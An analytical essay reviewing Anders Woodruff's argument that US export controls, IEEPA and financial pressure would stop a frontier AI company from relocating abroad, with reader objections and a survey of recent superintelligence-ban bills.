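In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Anders Woodruff argues that the president could easily stop a frontier lab from moving abroad and probably would. To escape the government's influence, a lab would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. If it rented computing power from American cloud companies, it would still be within the government's reach.

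The US government could use export controls to keep a lab's chips in the country, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop its money and model weights from leaving. Neither would require a new vote in Congress, whereas Woodruff thinks the president would need Congress's consent to nationalise a lab. The lab also could not leave unnoticed, because it would have to coordinate the departure of hundreds or thousands of people. If all this is right, a lab that threatens to leave over a new regulation is bluffing.

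### Chips

Taking a chip out of the United States is an export even if nobody sells it. The Commerce Department does not generally require a licence for advanced chips going to a close ally such as France, so to require one it would have to change its rules or send the lab a private letter. That would be quick, judging by the June order, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

Smuggling would not solve the problem. Woodruff notes that smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier lab would need to move millions. The lab would also need enough electricity to run them. A million chips like Nvidia's GB300 would draw 2 to 2.5 gigawatts, at least twice the capacity Mistral hopes to have by 2030.

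Online commenters on the essay pointed out that frontier labs do not necessarily run their own data centres. A lab could move its headquarters to Paris and keep renting chips in Texas. This would probably work for a while, because BIS does not generally treat remote use as an export. But the government could still pressure the cloud provider, and an American law limiting large training runs would presumably apply to the machines in Texas wherever the lab was based.

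Another reader argued that existing chips hardly matter over two years or more compared with where companies make and install new ones. The foreign direct product rule can cover new chips from Taiwan too, which limits how much this helps a departing lab. A lab that moved its headquarters abroad could also lose the exemption that qualifying American companies have when they send chips to places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

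The chip premise therefore looks strong. Its weakest part is Woodruff's assumption that nearly all the chips are in the United States. Woodruff found no good estimates of where each frontier company's computing power is, and a lab with large data centres abroad would have a head start on moving.

### Blocking an American company

IEEPA requires a threat from abroad and a foreign interest in the property to be blocked. An American company leaving California does not neatly fit these conditions.

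Woodruff expects the government to argue that the threat is frontier AI falling outside American control. Courts rarely second-guess a president's declaration of an emergency, so the argument would probably succeed if the lab were moving to Shenzhen. It is less convincing for a move to Toronto. However, President Trump declared an emergency over drugs from Canada in 2025, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling did not depend on whether that emergency was real.

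The condition about foreign interests is easier to meet than it looks. If the lab sold its models to a new French parent, the parent would have an interest in them. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to unfreeze the assets of an Illinois charity suspected of financing terrorism. The court reasoned that the test is who benefits from property rather than who holds legal title to it. Before the lab dealt with any foreigner, the president would have much less basis for using IEEPA. The law would not normally cover a payment from the lab's bank in San Francisco to an American employee living in the city.

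An American lab would also have constitutional rights that most foreign targets lack. In 2011 another appeals court held that the Treasury had violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, by freezing an Oregon charity's assets without a warrant. The lab could invoke the major questions doctrine too, because blocking a company for moving abroad would be a new use of IEEPA. Woodruff is right that the tariff ruling concerned taxes, not prohibitions, but that distinction does not settle how a court would treat this prohibition.

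The lab might win in court and still be ruined, because a company whose assets are frozen cannot easily pay staff while it waits for a ruling. Much would depend on whether it could get an early injunction.

### Banks and investors

According to Woodruff, a lab that left would lose its American banks and investors, and every international bank that wanted to do business in the United States. That would happen only if OFAC blocked the lab. Companies have moved abroad without losing their banks and investors. Medtronic, an American medical device maker, moved its legal home to Ireland in 2015 and kept running its business from Minnesota.

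If OFAC did block the lab, banks would probably close its accounts, as predicted. European banks closed the accounts of judges at the International Criminal Court, who posed much less commercial risk than an AI company in open conflict with the US government.

One reader thought Woodruff could have relied on money alone. The reader cited figures from the data company Crunchbase that put 2025 venture capital investment at about $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. A ban on American investment would therefore hurt a departing lab badly even if its bank accounts stayed open. But the United States would have to impose a new ban, because its current outbound investment rules do not cover a lab in France.

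### Model weights and what the staff know

Woodruff also writes that moving the intellectual property would be illegal. A reader replied that no export restriction seemed to apply to model weights, and the reader has the stronger argument under present rules. The January 2025 control on weights no longer applies, so a lab could probably copy its own model to a server in Paris today without a licence.

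Another private letter could make the transfer illegal, but only if it arrived before the lab copied its weights. A lab that planned ahead could send them abroad before it announced anything. Woodruff expects the government to notice, because a highly capable model that appeared without long training runs would look suspicious. But detection would matter much less if the transfer had been legal when it happened.

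A copied model would not keep a lab at the frontier for long, because competitors would train better ones within months and the lab would need chips to match them. Its researchers' knowledge would stay useful for longer. Woodruff doubts that what individuals can memorise would be enough to compete with American companies. That seems too confident, because a few experienced people who know which approaches failed can save a new lab a great deal of money.

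### Would Washington try to stop it?

Woodruff thinks officials of both parties, and most of the public, would support stopping a frontier lab from moving abroad, because its departure would threaten the American lead in AI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan called keeping that lead a "national security imperative". A Biden administration rule, since withdrawn, had gone further in one respect by requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

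President Trump's remarks support this. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the American lead, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The US government has also acted against departures that mattered far less. In April 2016 the drug company Pfizer gave up a $160 billion merger that would have moved its legal home to Ireland but left its laboratories and factories where they were. Days earlier, the Treasury had changed the tax rules to make such moves less attractive.

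The obvious objection is that the US government lets American companies sell advanced chips abroad, some of them even to China. A reader made this point and warned Woodruff not to underestimate "the forces of capitalism". Woodruff accepted it as fair evidence that the administration might be more permissive, but only weak evidence, for these reasons:

- Chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States, while a departing lab would take some of them away.
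- Officials can defend chip sales as a way to make other countries rely on American technology. They have no similar defence for letting a headquarters leave.
- Washington can stop selling chips later, but it would struggle to bring a company back.

The third point is the most persuasive. Some members of Congress from both parties also want tighter controls on chips. The Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions* would require licences for exporting certain processors, and its supporters include the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen. But members who want to keep chips from China may not want to freeze an American company that is moving to London. The company's wealthy shareholders in the United States would lobby hard against a freeze.

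### Would an ally protect the lab?

Woodruff expects Washington to stop a lab from moving to an allied country too, perhaps with narrower measures such as prosecuting the lab's leaders or cutting it off from American cloud services. Woodruff cites as one precedent the secondary sanctions used to push European companies out of Iran, which European governments resisted with little success. They might try harder for a frontier lab, which would be worth much more to them than the Iran trade, but they could not supply the chips it would need.

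Some readers doubted that the lab had anywhere to go. One saw only three independent powers, the United States, China and the EU, and thought any smaller country would end up following one of them. Another suggested Canada, and a third replied that Canada trades too much with the United States to resist it. Someone also replied that a country hosting something close to human-level AI might become much more independent, which would give Washington another reason to stop the move.

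The host country might also have its own rules on AI, or adopt new ones after the lab arrives. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations generally face extra safety obligations if they offer those models in Europe, wherever the developers are based. Some British legislators want to ban the development of superintelligent AI, and the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

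Woodruff's conclusion holds for a sudden move by a whole company that wants to stay at the frontier. It is weaker for a company that spends years building data centres, bringing in foreign investors and moving staff before it changes its legal home. Woodruff predicts a backlash to gradual moves too, but each step would look like ordinary expansion, and officials would have to decide which one to stop.

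### Researchers who leave and start again

A reader mentioned Mistral, which was founded by people from American companies and buys American chips without objection from the US government. Woodruff agreed that staff could probably move abroad, but not with the company's intellectual property, its money or enough of its chips. Politicians could also act more easily against a mass departure than against "the trickle of people to Mistral".

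Several researchers have since shown that they can replace the money. These three European labs announced their first large funding rounds between December 2025 and April 2026:

| Lab | Founder's background | First large round | Some American investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence, London | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Google |
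| AMI Labs, Paris | Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | $1.03 billion | Greycroft, Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia |
| Gradium, Paris | Neil Zeghidour, formerly of Meta and Google DeepMind | $70 million | FirstMark Capital, Eric Schmidt |

These labs suggest that American investors will fund a lab in London or Paris if they believe in its founder. The labs are poor evidence that developers are leaving the United States to escape its rules. Silver and Zeghidour already worked in Europe, and LeCun's public reasons for leaving Meta were about research. Gradium makes voice models and does not need a frontier lab's computing power.

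Even a billion dollars is very little for a frontier lab. Ineffable's funding round would pay for about 2 per cent of a gigawatt of computing, by Mensch's estimate of the cost. These labs will need much more money and many more chips to reach the frontier, and they will probably get much of both from Americans.

The US government has few ways to stop the researchers themselves from leaving. California does not enforce most non-compete agreements, and IEEPA expressly exempts ordinary travel. Foreign citizens can go home, and Americans could keep working in Paris unless OFAC blocked their new employer.

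The Commerce Department has restricted Americans' work abroad before. In October 2022 it barred US persons from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and some Chinese chip companies soon lost American employees. But Congress has tied that power to weapons and to foreign military, security or intelligence services, so it would be hard to use against engineers at a civilian lab in Paris.

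Trade secrets are the more realistic danger, given the sanctions on Zhisuan and its alleged backer. General skill and experience are not trade secrets, but the boundary is often unclear when someone remembers exactly how a former employer trained its best model.

### A foreign lab that exceeds an American limit

Suppose the United States limited AI development at home and a lab in Paris continued its work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the most sweeping recent proposal for such a limit. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

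The Act would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A Paris lab would presumably need a charter to sell its most advanced models in the United States.

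The Act relies mainly on diplomacy to address development abroad. Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, adds "allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere in the world. The summary does not mention financial sanctions.

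Bernie Sanders' proposed superintelligence ban could still cut foreign labs off from American investors, even without sanctions on the labs. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so the ban might not cover British researchers working in London. But a venture fund that wired them money from California would be acting in the United States, so the ban could apply to the fund.

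An earlier bill came closer to using American power to change other countries' AI laws. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, would halt construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a safety law. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries and companies without comparable protections, including for workers.

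Restricting new chips would do little to stop a lab that already has enough. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need about 292,000 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. The 13,800 chips that Mistral borrowed money to buy could together do it in about three weeks, even if they were no faster than H100s. To stop such a lab, Washington would have to threaten its money, customers or suppliers.

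No bill in Congress appears to propose secondary sanctions to enforce a limit on AI development. The nearest model is the *China Technology Transfer Control Act of 2025*, which would require the president to use IEEPA to block the property of certain foreigners involved in supplying sensitive technology to China or buying it from there. A similar law on AI could block the property of a lab that trained above the limit, then threaten sanctions against the foreign banks and cloud companies that kept serving it.

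IEEPA would suit this case much better than it suits a departing American company. The lab and its property would be foreign, and the president could describe what it was building as a threat from abroad, so the president might not need a new law.

Enforcement would be harder, because a bank can check a customer's name against a list but cannot count the operations in a training run. If the law punished banks for serving any lab above the limit, many banks would drop all AI developers, including those well below it. OFAC could reduce this over-compliance by naming the offending labs itself, but it would need reliable information from inside foreign data centres.

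The threat would also depend on American labs obeying the same limit. If they kept training larger models under exemptions, European governments would see the sanctions as protection for American companies and would have good reason to retaliate. An agreement with the host government would avoid most of these problems, because the host could inspect the data centre and order it to stop. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Roll Call reports that Trump has rejected what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.
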